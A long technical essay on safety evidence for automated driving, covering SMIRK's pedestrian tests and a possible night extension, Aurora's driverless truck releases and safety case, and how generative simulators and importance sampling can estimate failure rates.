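For the last AMLAS stage, the team combined starting position, distance, appearance, walking speed, direction and car speed into 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios. They selected 25 that together include every pair of values, added 13 with basic shapes instead of pedestrians, and repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked in every pedestrian scenario and in none of the scenarios with shapes.

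Two of the 25 original scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. The tests required only that SMIRK start braking, so both collisions counted as passes. Both would be failures under the no-contact rule in FMVSS 127.

Even if the 50 pedestrian runs are independent, they show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of such encounters. Eight of the runs used the construction worker. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would still have a 47% chance of passing all eight.

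### What an extension to night would need

Borg and colleagues suggest using SMIRK to study how to extend an ODD. Aurora has extended one on real roads by adding night driving to its driverless trucks' daytime operation. Adding night to SMIRK's ODD would affect every stage of the safety case.

The team would first have to define night, including the range of ambient light, the street lighting and the headlamp setting. They would also have to reconsider the hazard ratings, because a driver sees less at night and is less likely to brake in time for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed. This weakens the case for accepting more misses to reduce ghost braking.

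Night would need its own numerical limits. If night scenes made up 10% of the close-range images and SMIRK missed 0.2% of pedestrians by day, it could miss 68% at night and still meet an overall limit of 7%. The team would also have to decide whether to keep the 80-metre requirement, because a person in dark clothes may be hard to see by low beams at that distance. Full braking at 0.9 g from 70 km/h takes about 21 metres, so the team could accept later detection and a smaller safety margin. Or it could lower the top speed at night to 50 km/h, at which a car covers 56 metres in four seconds.

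SMIRK's data requirements call for the full range of conditions in the ODD, so adding night to the ODD would make the existing images insufficient. Four light levels, two headlamp settings and three kinds of clothing (dark, light and reflective) would give 24 combinations. Repeating the pedestrian scenes for each would take about 118,000 scenes and 4.4 terabytes. A simulator can generate that many, but the team would have to show that the simulated headlamp beams, camera noise and reflective strips look enough like real ones. The data would also need objects that could be mistaken for people at night, such as reflective posts and patches of light on a wet road, in place of cubes and cones.

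The IIHS results varied sharply with light level and clothing, so some light levels and outfits should appear only in the verification data, just as the team kept some pedestrian figures out of the training data.

The team would have to retrain both networks and choose new thresholds. In the dark, the detector would probably report real pedestrians with less confidence, and more of them would fall below the 0.448 threshold. The effect on the safety cage is harder to predict. An autoencoder trained on daytime images might reconstruct dark ones badly, causing the cage to reject real pedestrians. But dark images have little contrast, which keeps the squared differences between the original and the reconstruction small, so the cage's old threshold might accept almost anything.

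An earlier version of the cage gave the autoencoder the whole image. It showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not reliably pick out the basic shapes because the background swamped them. A system approved only for daytime could use a whole-image check to detect when it had left its ODD, alongside a separate check on each detected object.

Verification should count encounters. It takes 42 independent encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than 7% of encounters, and 299 to show a rate below 1%. Repeating this for all 24 combinations would take about 1,000 encounters for the 7% limit or 7,200 for the 1% limit. Covering every pair of values would keep the number of whole-system scenarios small, but it could miss a combination of three, such as a child, dark clothing and low beams.

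### Directing a small review budget with RISC

A developer who has collected the data still needs people to examine failures and check labels, and they can look at only a fraction of the images. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a way to choose that fraction, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). Engineers list risky slices, with suggestions from a language model if they wish, and give each a weight. The weight increases with the severity of a missed hazard, with how common the condition is, and with the danger that good average results make people trust the system too much. It decreases if the hazard is easy to detect. The score of an image x is then

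r(x) = Σ wᵢzᵢ(x) + λu(x)

where wᵢ is the weight of slice i, and zᵢ(x) is 1 if the image belongs to that slice and 0 otherwise. The optional last term can raise the score of images on which the detector is uncertain. In Hüger's example, night has a weight of 0.19, pedestrians close to vehicles 0.23, small or distant pedestrians 0.15, glare 0.11, crowds 0.08 and blur 0.05. An image with a crowd of small pedestrians beside a car therefore scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46. These weights are engineering judgements, and reviewers examine the highest-scoring images first.

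Hüger tested RISC on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, using a small YOLO detector and a limit of 200 selected images. The score was the share of selected images that both belonged to a risky slice and contained at least one pedestrian the detector had missed. Random selection scored 34.0%, a simple hand-written rule 35.0% and RISC 98.5%.

Much of this improvement comes from excluding images that could not count toward the score. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no risky slice, so the expected score of a random selection was at most about 37%. The random selection scored 34%, so roughly 93% of the images in risky slices must have contained a miss. Choosing at random from those slices alone would probably have worked almost as well as ranking by weight.

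The method can also overlook images in which the detector misses everyone, which are the kind a reviewer should see. Hüger used the detector's own output to tag small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles, so these images get none of those tags and usually score zero. This may be why the detector missed 95.5% of individual pedestrians in the random selection but only 87.3% in the RISC selection. Human labels or a simulator's settings would be a better basis for the tags.

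Night received the second-highest weight, but only two of the 1,000 images were tagged as night, and RISC selected both. Tu et al. put the night share of Zenseact's data at 19%, so either the sample was unusual or the test for low brightness missed most night scenes, perhaps because street lighting made them too bright to be tagged. Recording the time of day with each image would help settle this.

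RISC requires the developer to report such a slice as insufficiently covered. Two independent images without a miss would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. Ranking can help reviewers find existing night images, but it cannot supply missing ones. Hüger suggests that future versions reserve part of the budget for each slice and keep a random sample for comparison. For a night version of SMIRK, the team could reserve a share of the budget for each combination of light, headlamp setting and clothing.

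### ISO/PAS 8800 and the safety of datasets

SMIRK is older than ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers AI in safety-related systems on series-production vehicles, with a focus on machine learning. ISO 21448 deals with shortcomings in a vehicle function generally, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 describes the properties of an AI system that can support a claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also has a clause on data.

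*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies the specification to datasets, using nine properties from it: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. In one of the paper's examples, a dataset is incomplete because it has no night images although the system is meant to operate at night. A dataset lacks independence if neighbouring video frames appear in both training and test data, or if all the data come from the same streets, weather and traffic. SMIRK's developers avoided the problem with neighbouring frames by putting different figures in the training and test data, but they used the same surroundings throughout.

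Abbaspour and colleagues also recommend analysing the dataset for hazards before training. In one established method, reviewers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design and ask what could follow. For a night dataset, they might consider the effects of no reflective clothing, fewer distant pedestrians or wrong labels in dark areas. If reviewers had applied this method to SMIRK's training data, they could have asked about work clothes before the safety cage rejected the construction worker.

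The sample requirements are easier to check than to justify. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated. Software can check this, but a dataset of 10,000 annotated images of sunny roads would pass. A requirement for night driving would have to specify how many independent encounters the dataset must contain in each slice.

Public datasets need such checks too. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed the documentation of several, including nuScenes and Waymo's, and found clear evidence of traceability but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness. For these two datasets, they found no evidence that the training and test data were independent. A developer who uses night scenes from them for testing should check whether the same places appear in the training data.

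## Aurora's driverless trucks: from daytime to night and rain

Aurora, a US company, makes the Aurora Driver, a self-driving system for heavy trucks. A loaded truck weighs up to 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) and cruises at 65 mph, mostly on highways. In 2025 Aurora had a safety case for driverless operation by day and wanted to add night driving, then driving in bad weather. A night version of SMIRK poses the same problem, but in simulation rather than on real roads.

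### Four releases in ten months

At the end of April 2025, Aurora began hauling freight without a driver during the day between its Dallas and Houston terminals. A second software release added night driving in July, and a third added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso in October. The fourth, which Aurora announced in February 2026, added driving in rain, fog and heavy wind, and extended the network to Phoenix.

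The company had commercial reasons for each step. US rules allow a human truck driver 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, but the 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes at least 15 hours. A driverless truck limited to daylight would lose most of its advantage over a human driver on such a route. Weather also constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025.

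Aurora took longer to clear its driverless trucks for rain than for night, although its development trucks already drove in rain with a human on board. In *Aurora's autonomous trucks are now driving at night*, chief executive Chris Urmson said the development trucks handled rain well enough that most people would wonder why the commercial trucks were not allowed to drive in it. He explained that Aurora had not finished validating driving in rain. He expected to finish by the end of 2025, but Aurora released the capability in early 2026.

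Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gave the launch limits for wind as 25 mph sustained and 35 mph in gusts, and ruled out icy roads. The February announcement has no comparable figures for rainfall, visibility or the new wind limit, so an outsider cannot tell how dense a fog the ODD now allows.

### What the safety case claims

The top claim in Aurora's Safety Case Framework is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently, it fails safely, the company keeps improving it, it withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. These are divided into narrower claims, for a total of 460 according to slides from Aurora (2024). The lowest-level claims rest directly on evidence. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework development and tailoring* distinguishes product evidence, such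 as test results, from process evidence, which shows that people produced those results with enough rigour and independence.

Aurora tailors its safety case to each use. When a human operator is in the cab, the case includes claims about the operator's training and ability to take over. For driverless trucks, Aurora has to replace these with claims about the system. Aurora must also have a complete safety case for each release, covering the operational design domain (ODD) in which that release will run.

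A Safety Review Board of senior leaders makes the final decision. It receives the status of the safety case, the test results, the risk assessments and a report on whether operations staff are ready. Aurora says the board can approve the planned operations, approve them with restrictions or postpone them.

A failed test does not necessarily stop a release. If the software fails a requirement, staff record the risk, and the board can have it fixed or reduced, or accept it. This is normal in safety engineering, but a completed safety case may therefore contain requirements the system did not meet. Aurora describes its bar for acceptable performance without giving numbers, so readers cannot compare its written limits with those used in testing, as they could with SMIRK's safety case.

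### Supervised driving and recorded scenes

Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025) presents the company's evidence for the night release, starting with driving experience. Between the start of 2023 and August 2025, trucks with human operators on board delivered more than 3,000 loads at night over 700,000 miles. That is about 230 miles per load, close to the distance from Dallas to Houston, so much of the driving probably repeated the same road. Repetition is useful for a system that will work on that road, but it adds less to the variety of people, clothing and lighting the system has encountered.

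Recordings from such trips also supply most of Aurora's perception tests. If a truck passes debris in its lane, specialists review the footage and label what the object was and whether it moved. Engineers then run each new version of the perception software on the same recording and compare its output with the labels. This method is useful for night driving because the image noise and weak echoes are genuine. It also quickly shows whether an update has made the system worse at recognizing objects it used to detect.

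However, a replayed recording still shows the original drive, even if new software would have braked earlier. Aurora therefore tests both perception alone and the whole system, including motion planning (Aurora, *Seeing with superhuman clarity*, 2026). Whole-system tests matter because a small change in a distant object's estimated position can change which side the truck passes it on.

### Crashes as test cases

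Recordings contain few emergencies, so Aurora also reconstructs crashes. Before the daytime launch, it examined fatal collisions from 2018 to 2022 on the Dallas–Houston route that involved human-driven trucks of the heaviest US class. Using available crash data, it simulated these collisions with its own system, the Aurora Driver, driving the truck or car that had started each one. The Aurora Driver could have been driving that vehicle in 29 cases, and Aurora reports that the system would have prevented all of these collisions.

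For night driving, the company again reconstructed several crashes from that route, then varied the time of day and the vehicles' size, distance and speed. One crash can produce hundreds of tests this way. The variations help the company find the point at which the system begins to fail, for example by moving a stopped car closer until the truck can no longer avoid it.

The reconstructions are weaker statistical evidence than a score of 29 out of 29 suggests. Even if the cases were a random sample of future crashes and the simulation were perfect, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%. The hundreds of variations do not lower it much, because they share the same road and basic sequence of events. The sample also consists of crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. A computer does not get tired, so it should do well in many of these situations, but it may have other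 crashes that no human would have had, and the records do not include those.

A simulator that gives the software a ready-made list of objects tests the truck's decisions but not its perception, and the list is the same at noon as at midnight. To test whether the truck would have detected a dark car without lights, the simulator must produce camera, lidar and radar signals. In early 2025 Aurora was still developing realistic sensor simulation, so most of its perception tests used recordings. By January 2026 it listed such simulation, including reconstructions from NHTSA's crash database, as part of its test suite. It is unclear from the night announcement which kind of simulation Aurora used for the varied crashes. Waymo has since gone further and uses a learned model to generate whole scenes, including sensor data.

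### The person nobody had seen

Aurora's safety report includes a chart of the pedestrians its trucks had encountered, arranged by location (off the road, near a vehicle on the shoulder, or in a lane) and posture (standing, crouching or lying down). People became rarer and harder to see towards one corner of the chart, and the entry for people lying in a lane is "None observed on public roads".

This finding is little help in estimating how often the trucks will meet such a person. Even if all 700,000 supervised night miles contained none, the zero-failure rule would only put the rate below one per 233,000 miles. Aurora plans to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If each drove 100,000 miles a year, the fleet could meet up to 86 people lying in its path each year and still be consistent with that record. The true number is probably far lower, but the mileage alone cannot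 show this. The count would also omit anyone whom both the software and the human operator missed.

Aurora's staff staged scenes on closed test tracks, where they recorded people lying parallel to the lane, across it and diagonally, and built large datasets from the recordings. The practice is several years old. *Capability spotlight* (Ramakrishna, 2022) describes volunteers who wore costumes, carried unusual objects or used wheelchairs and roller skates on tracks and office lots while parked vehicles recorded them. Employees brought their children so that the system could learn how children move.

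These recordings suit training better than testing. The volunteers know they are taking part, the surface is clean, and a parked vehicle does not record how the view changes as a truck approaches at 65 mph. Ramakrishna writes that the data go into both training and test sets, but does not say whether Aurora keeps each volunteer in only one set, as SMIRK's developers did with their figures. The safety report lists the positions people lay in, but not their clothing or the lighting.

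Aurora also argues that its trucks do not depend on having seen every kind of object before. Its main perception software tracks known categories such as cars and pedestrians. A second component, the Remainder Explainer, processes the sensor returns that the first leaves unexplained and estimates whether they come from a solid obstacle. It then gives the object a learned score for how important it is to avoid. Near El Paso, a truck detected and drove round a burnt-out trailer unlike anything in its training data. Another recording shows the system detecting a table on a dark highway before headlights would have revealed it.

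This is the opposite of SMIRK's safety cage, which discarded whatever looked unfamiliar and so rejected the construction worker. A truck that treats unexplained returns as possible obstacles is less likely to ignore a person in an unusual position, but it could still do so if the software scores that person too low. The software has to give a low score to a tumbleweed or a plastic bag, so that the truck doesn't brake hard for rubbish, without giving one to a person under a dark coat. The trailer and the table show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

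### How the lidar works in the dark

Aurora attributes safe night driving mainly to its long-range lidar, FirstLight, which can detect objects more than 450 metres away. FirstLight uses frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) technology, which sends out a continuous beam instead of separate pulses. The beam's frequency rises steadily, a pattern called a chirp, and the sensor keeps a little of the light inside as a reference.

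An echo from an object at distance R comes back after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the frequency of the outgoing beam has risen. When the sensor mixes the echo with the reference, the two produce a beat at the difference between their frequencies:

f = S × 2R/c

Here S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. If it rises by 1 gigahertz in 10 microseconds (an illustrative figure, not Aurora's), an echo from 450 metres returns after 3 microseconds and the beat frequency is 300 megahertz. An object at half the distance produces half the beat frequency.

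Movement also changes the frequency, through the Doppler effect. With a 1,550-nanometre laser, common in this type of lidar, approaching an object at 65 mph raises the echo's frequency by about 37 megahertz. A typical design separates the effects of distance and speed by following the rising chirp with a falling one. The beat is then 263 megahertz during the rising chirp and 337 during the falling one. Their average gives the distance, and half their difference gives the speed.

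As with any lidar, darkness does not weaken the echo. Mixing the echo with the strong reference also makes faint returns easier to detect, because the strength of the beat depends on both. Sunlight and other vehicles' lidars do not match the chirp, so they interfere less.

The speed measurement is most useful for traffic, where it can show almost at once that a car ahead has stopped. It helps less with the pedestrians who are hardest to detect, because the Doppler effect registers only movement along the beam. Someone crossing the road at a right angle has almost no movement in that direction, and someone lying in the lane approaches the truck at the same speed as the road surface around them. The software has to detect these people by their shape and by how strongly they reflect the laser. Black clothing may reflect little of it, and Aurora's night announcement gives the 450-metre range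 but not how reflective the object must be.

### Fifteen seconds of warning

At 65 mph a truck covers 29 metres a second, so detection at 450 metres gives it 15.5 seconds before it reaches the object. To compare this with a stopping distance, assume that one second passes before the brakes reach full force, and that a loaded truck then slows at a steady 0.4 g on a dry road, less than half of what a car can manage. It stops in

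29 + 29² / (2 × 0.4 × 9.81) ≈ 137 metres

On a wet road, with an assumed 0.2 g, it needs about 244 metres.

Aurora also expresses the range as a head start in seconds. Its own pages give about nine seconds over conventional lidar, while Slashdot quotes the company as saying up to 11 seconds over a human driver. The two figures are compatible, since headlights reach less far than conventional lidar. But the nine-second figure is slightly high, because Aurora also writes that FirstLight has nearly twice the range of conventional lidar. That would add at most 225 metres, or 7.7 seconds at 65 mph.

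The table uses both head starts as stated and subtracts them from 450 metres. It also includes a real example from a video on the page *Detecting a pedestrian at night*, in which an Aurora truck detects a person on the shoulder from over 300 metres away and changes lanes.

| Who or what detects the object | Distance | Time to reach it | Room left after a dry stop | Room left after a wet stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
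| FirstLight, stated range | 450 m | 15.5 s | 313 m | 206 m |
| FirstLight, pedestrian in the video | 300 m | 10.3 s | 163 m | 56 m |
| Conventional lidar, from the nine seconds | 189 m | 6.5 s | 52 m | none (55 m short) |
| Human driver, from the eleven seconds | 130 m | 4.5 s | none (6 m short) | none (114 m short) |

On these assumptions, long range is almost a requirement for a heavy truck at highway speed on a dark, wet road. The margin would let the truck spend several seconds identifying an object and still stop in time. Aurora (2026) reports that the next version of the lidar has a range of 1,000 metres and allows 34 seconds of planning time, which implies the same speed.

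This margin would be much smaller for a person lying down. Seen from the front, an adult lying along the lane has roughly a sixth of the visible area of a standing adult. If the software needs the same number of laser points to detect either, the detection distance falls by a factor of the square root of six, from 300 metres to a little over 120. The truck could not then stop in time even on a dry road, and would have to steer around the person. This is a rough estimate, but it explains why the empty corner of Aurora's chart matters more than the specified range.

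Fog and dust shorten the range of all the sensors. Aurora's software responds by relying more on radar and slowing the truck, and in the worst conditions the truck leaves the highway or pulls over. The truck has to slow down substantially. If fog limited reliable detection to 100 metres on a wet road, it would have to slow to about 40 mph to stop within that distance.

### What half a million miles can show

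By June 2026 Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles. In its results for that quarter, Aurora (2026) reported no collision attributed to the Aurora Driver. By the zero-failure rule, the rate of such collisions was therefore below 3 in 440,000, or about one per 147,000 miles, with 95% confidence. The total had passed 500,000 miles by 8 October, according to a company post that Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* cites. If there has still been no such collision, the bound falls to one per 167,000 miles.

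The figure is weaker for night and rain. Aurora does not break these miles down by light or weather. If a third of them were at night, the bound for night would be only one per 56,000 miles. About 250,000 miles had accumulated by January 2026, before the fourth release, so the version that drives in rain and fog accounts for at most half of the total. The figure also covers only "attributed" collisions, which leaves out those that the company considers someone else's fault.

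Aurora's planned growth would improve the evidence quickly for minor collisions but slowly for deaths. With 200 trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year, Aurora could show a rate below one attributed collision per million miles after less than two months without one. Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles would take 15 years without a death. For rare, severe events, Aurora therefore has to rely on the tests and the safety case, and can use the mileage only as a check on them.

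### Who has checked the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Aurora, though two outside firms have examined parts of it. In 2024 TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, spent two months auditing Aurora's safety management system, which covers how Aurora reports, assigns and manages risks. TÜV SÜD approved the system, but the audit did not test whether the trucks detect pedestrians.

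The second audit came closer because it covered the safety case itself. Over three months, the safety consultancy Edge Case (2026) reviewed the case's whole structure, examined a sample of its claims, and concluded that hard facts support them. Aurora hired the firm, and Urmson sits on its board, although Edge Case states that he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. The announcement does not identify the sampled claims, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone outside Aurora has examined the evidence for night driving.

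Trucking and safety groups want more information about driverless trucks. In October 2025 the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, complained that mostly voluntary federal reporting leaves the public uninformed about them, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). A year later regulators let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead of the warning triangles a driver would set out after stopping on the shoulder. The Truck Safety Coalition objected to a "scarcity of information", Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports.

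In *Guiding the Industry*, Aurora's safety chief, Beuse (2025), argued that the company is unusually open and that for years it was the only one to publish its safety case framework. Aurora has been open about the structure of its safety argument, but the first published version contained only the top four levels of claims, and the test results sit at the bottom. Aurora also publishes the number of its tests, which was 2.7 million for the launch and over four million for the February release. Without the pass marks or the number of independent situations tested, these totals show more about how much Aurora tested than about how well its system performed.

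Less than three weeks after the launch, PACCAR, which builds the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat. In *Updating our driverless operations*, Aurora said it agreed out of respect for a long-time partner, but maintained that its tests and analysis showed an observer was unnecessary for safety. It also said the observer would not operate the truck. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. Both statements can be true, but a collision record is stronger evidence of safety if nobody in the cab could have prevented a crash.

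Aurora planned for its second generation of trucks, built by another manufacturer, to run without an observer. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) dates their launch to July 2026. The fleet has driven roughly 60,000 driverless miles since June. Even if the new trucks had driven all of those miles without a collision, that would only show that their collision rate is below one per 20,000 miles.

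## The Waymo World Model: testing in generated scenes

Aurora tests its perception software mainly on recorded scenes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also tests in scenes that never happened. In February 2026 it announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates the camera images and lidar points a car would record in a given scene. An engineer can ask for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, an elephant in the road, or a familiar street at night instead of at noon. Waymo published example videos, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

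### Replay, reconstruction and generation

The simplest kind of simulator replays a recording, as in Aurora's perception tests. The signals and their noise are real, but the car cannot leave the path it originally took.

A reconstruction simulator partly removes this restriction by building a three-dimensional model of the recorded scene. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a great many soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and transparency until images rendered from the original camera positions match the recording. The software can then render images from other positions. These images are good near the original path, but further away they develop blurs and holes because they include surfaces the recording never showed. The method also works poorly for light or weather that differs from the recording.

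A generative simulator uses a model that has learned from many videos what scenes look like and how they change. It can fill in surfaces that no camera recorded and turn a daytime scene into a night scene. But a plausible picture of a dark street may show a pedestrian more clearly than a real camera would.

### How a video model becomes a driving simulator

Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes how the model turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through for a few minutes at 24 frames a second. Its training videos cover far more than driving, so it can draw on footage of events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as floods or tornadoes. Waymo then trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar points, with the points in the form Waymo's sensors would record.

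Engineers can control the generated scene in three ways. Text sets the time of day, the weather or the whole scene. A scene layout specifies the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Driving actions move the simulated car, so the view changes when the software under test steers or brakes. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data.

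Waymo has not published the technical details of its model, but the chipmaker NVIDIA has published those of a similar simulator that generates only camera images. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the company continued training its general video model, Cosmos, on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. Another AI model captioned the clips, and software drew a layout for each one, showing lane lines and boxes around vehicles and pedestrians from the camera's position.

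The model works on a compressed version of the video, an array of numbers x. In training, the software mixes x with random noise ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives this mixture with the caption and layout, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the video towards the noise. To generate a new video, the simulator starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction, guided by a new caption and layout. A later training stage reduces generation to two steps, which makes the simulator fast enough to use interactively. That stage also trains the model to continue from its own output, because small errors would otherwise build up from frame to frame.

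During a test, the driving software chooses a path, the simulator updates the layout, and the model generates the next few frames. The one-camera version generates eight frames in 118 milliseconds on a single high-end processor. The four-camera version generates 16 frames in 151 milliseconds on 16 processors.

This version generates frames in groups of sixteen, each covering 533 milliseconds of driving, and the car cannot change its chosen path within a group. At 40 km/h it travels almost 6 metres in that time, so this version is poorly suited to measuring emergency braking.

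### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA measured realism with the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistical features of real and generated videos and is lower when they are more alike. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that in 20-second scenes the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, so the scenes became less realistic as they went on. DeepMind's newer Genie 4, released as a preview in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, but TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* describes details drifting and objects abruptly changing or vanishing. If a pedestrian vanished during a driving test, the developer might wrongly count it as a missed detection.

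NVIDIA also ran an existing vehicle detector on 1,000 generated clips and compared its output with the layouts. The detector scored 0.400 out of a perfect 1. The results do not include the detector's score on the matching real clips, so they do not show how much of the shortfall comes from the generated images. The clips came from a collection that includes night, rain and fog, but the score averages all conditions and covers only vehicles.

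In another experiment, four driving systems each drove through 501 scenes, once in OmniDreams and once in NVIDIA's reconstruction simulator, NuRec. Ranked by how often they crashed or left the road, the systems came out in the same order in both simulators. NVIDIA concluded that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

This conclusion is too strong. The reference was another simulator, and NVIDIA counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where it expects NuRec to be accurate. Three of the four systems were also the same model with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. A correct ranking can help a developer choose between software versions, but a safety case must include an estimate of how often the chosen version fails.

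OmniDreams had a clearer advantage away from the recorded path, where its images remained much more stable while NuRec's deteriorated rapidly. However, OmniDreams needs much more computing power. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes another generative driving simulator, includes night and fog scenes but states that they are not a statistical evaluation.

### From simulated failures to a rate on the road

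A developer can fill a simulation with dangerous night scenes, but the share of failures will then be much higher than on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The developer gives each result the weight p(x)/q(x), and estimates the failure rate from n simulated encounters as

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

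where f is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls the weight a likelihood ratio.

Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 involves a person lying in the road at night. The developer simulates 20,000 encounters, half of them of this kind.

| Encounter | Share on the road, p | Share in simulation, q | Weight, p/q | Simulated | Failures | Weighted failures |
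|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person lying in the road at night | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Any other pedestrian | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The system failed in 1% of the simulated encounters. After weighting, the estimated failure rate on the road is 0.4/20,000, or one in 50,000 encounters. Random sampling would need about 10 million encounters to produce 200 failures, 500 times as many as the simulation needed.

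The estimate depends directly on how often the condition occurs on real roads, which more simulation cannot show. The same simulation results give a failure rate of one in 5,000 if people lie in the road in one encounter in 100, but one in 500,000 if they do so in one encounter in 10,000.

An upper limit on the real frequency is sometimes enough. For example, if Aurora's trucks truly met no one lying in a lane during supervised night driving, the rate of such encounters is below one per 233,000 miles. A system that failed in 2% of them would fail this way less than once per 11.7 million miles.

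The developer also needs much more evidence about ordinary encounters, though road driving can supply it. Ten thousand ordinary encounters without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 15 times the overall estimate. A single failure among them would have added more to that estimate than all 200 failures in the rare scenes did.

Generated scenes make the weights harder to calculate. If an engineer asks for "a person lying in the road at night", the model also determines the clothing, posture and street lighting. These details affect q(x), and the developer may not know how often the model produces each combination or how often it occurs on the road. In practice, the developer could set the most important properties explicitly, weight those, and check that the remaining details are realistic.

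The simulation must also include every kind of encounter in which the system could fail. If the model never generates people with reflective strips on their limbs, weighting cannot reveal the failures that IIHS found in the Honda and the Mazda.

### The 2023 study of accelerated testing

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023) is an influential demonstration of importance sampling. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to provoke crashes. Most vehicles behaved as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network could make one of them do something dangerous, such as cut in front of the car under test. They weighted each crash according to how likely those manoeuvres were in normal traffic.

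Training the network on every moment of driving failed because most moments were uneventful. The team removed the moments that could not lead to a crash, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and trained on the rest. Liu and Feng, two of the team, later called the underlying problem the "curse of rarity".

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic, compared with about one run in 6.3 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the runs with trained traffic gave an estimate of the normal-traffic crash rate that matched the direct estimate within the margins of error. To estimate that rate to within 30%, the team needed an average of 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre trips the speed-up was about 940 times. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles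 on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 runs. They calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each track.

These speed-ups apply to decisions in traffic, since the study varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not light or weather. Feng and colleagues suggest that the method could cover weather if researchers collected large amounts of real-world weather data. A night version would need data on how often each combination of darkness, clothing and street lighting occurs. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still cites the approach as evidence that learned methods can actively find failures, and adds a measure of risk at each moment to guide the learning.

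### Checking a simulator against real scenes

The most direct way to validate a simulator is to recreate recorded scenes and run the same software on both versions. *SaLF* (2025) did this with 187 highway sequences, comparing the detected objects, their predicted movements and the end points of the car's five-second plans.

The comparison should cover individual pedestrians as well as averages. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 people in the recordings and 20 of the same 1,000 in the simulated copies. If the misses were unrelated, fewer than one person, on average, would be missed in both. The simulator would then give the right miss rate for this detector without reproducing the causes of the misses, and it could give the wrong rate for a different detector.

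Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated bad weather in *S2R-Bench*. They trained detectors on clear-weather data from Beijing, then tested them on real bad-weather recordings and on clear scenes with weather effects added by software. The table gives average precision for cars, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed cars and false positives. Where the study used several simulation methods, the table shows the score closest to the real-weather result.

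| Detector and condition | Real | Closest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 23.1 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7 |
| Camera, strong light | 22.4 | 16.5 |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Lidar, strong light | 31.1 | 33.2 |

The simulation was reasonably accurate for light snow. In simulated fog, however, the camera detector scored almost three times as high as in real fog, and the lidar detector scored too low. A developer relying on these simulations could wrongly conclude that the two sensors work about equally well in fog, although the lidar detector's real score was nearly five times the camera detector's.

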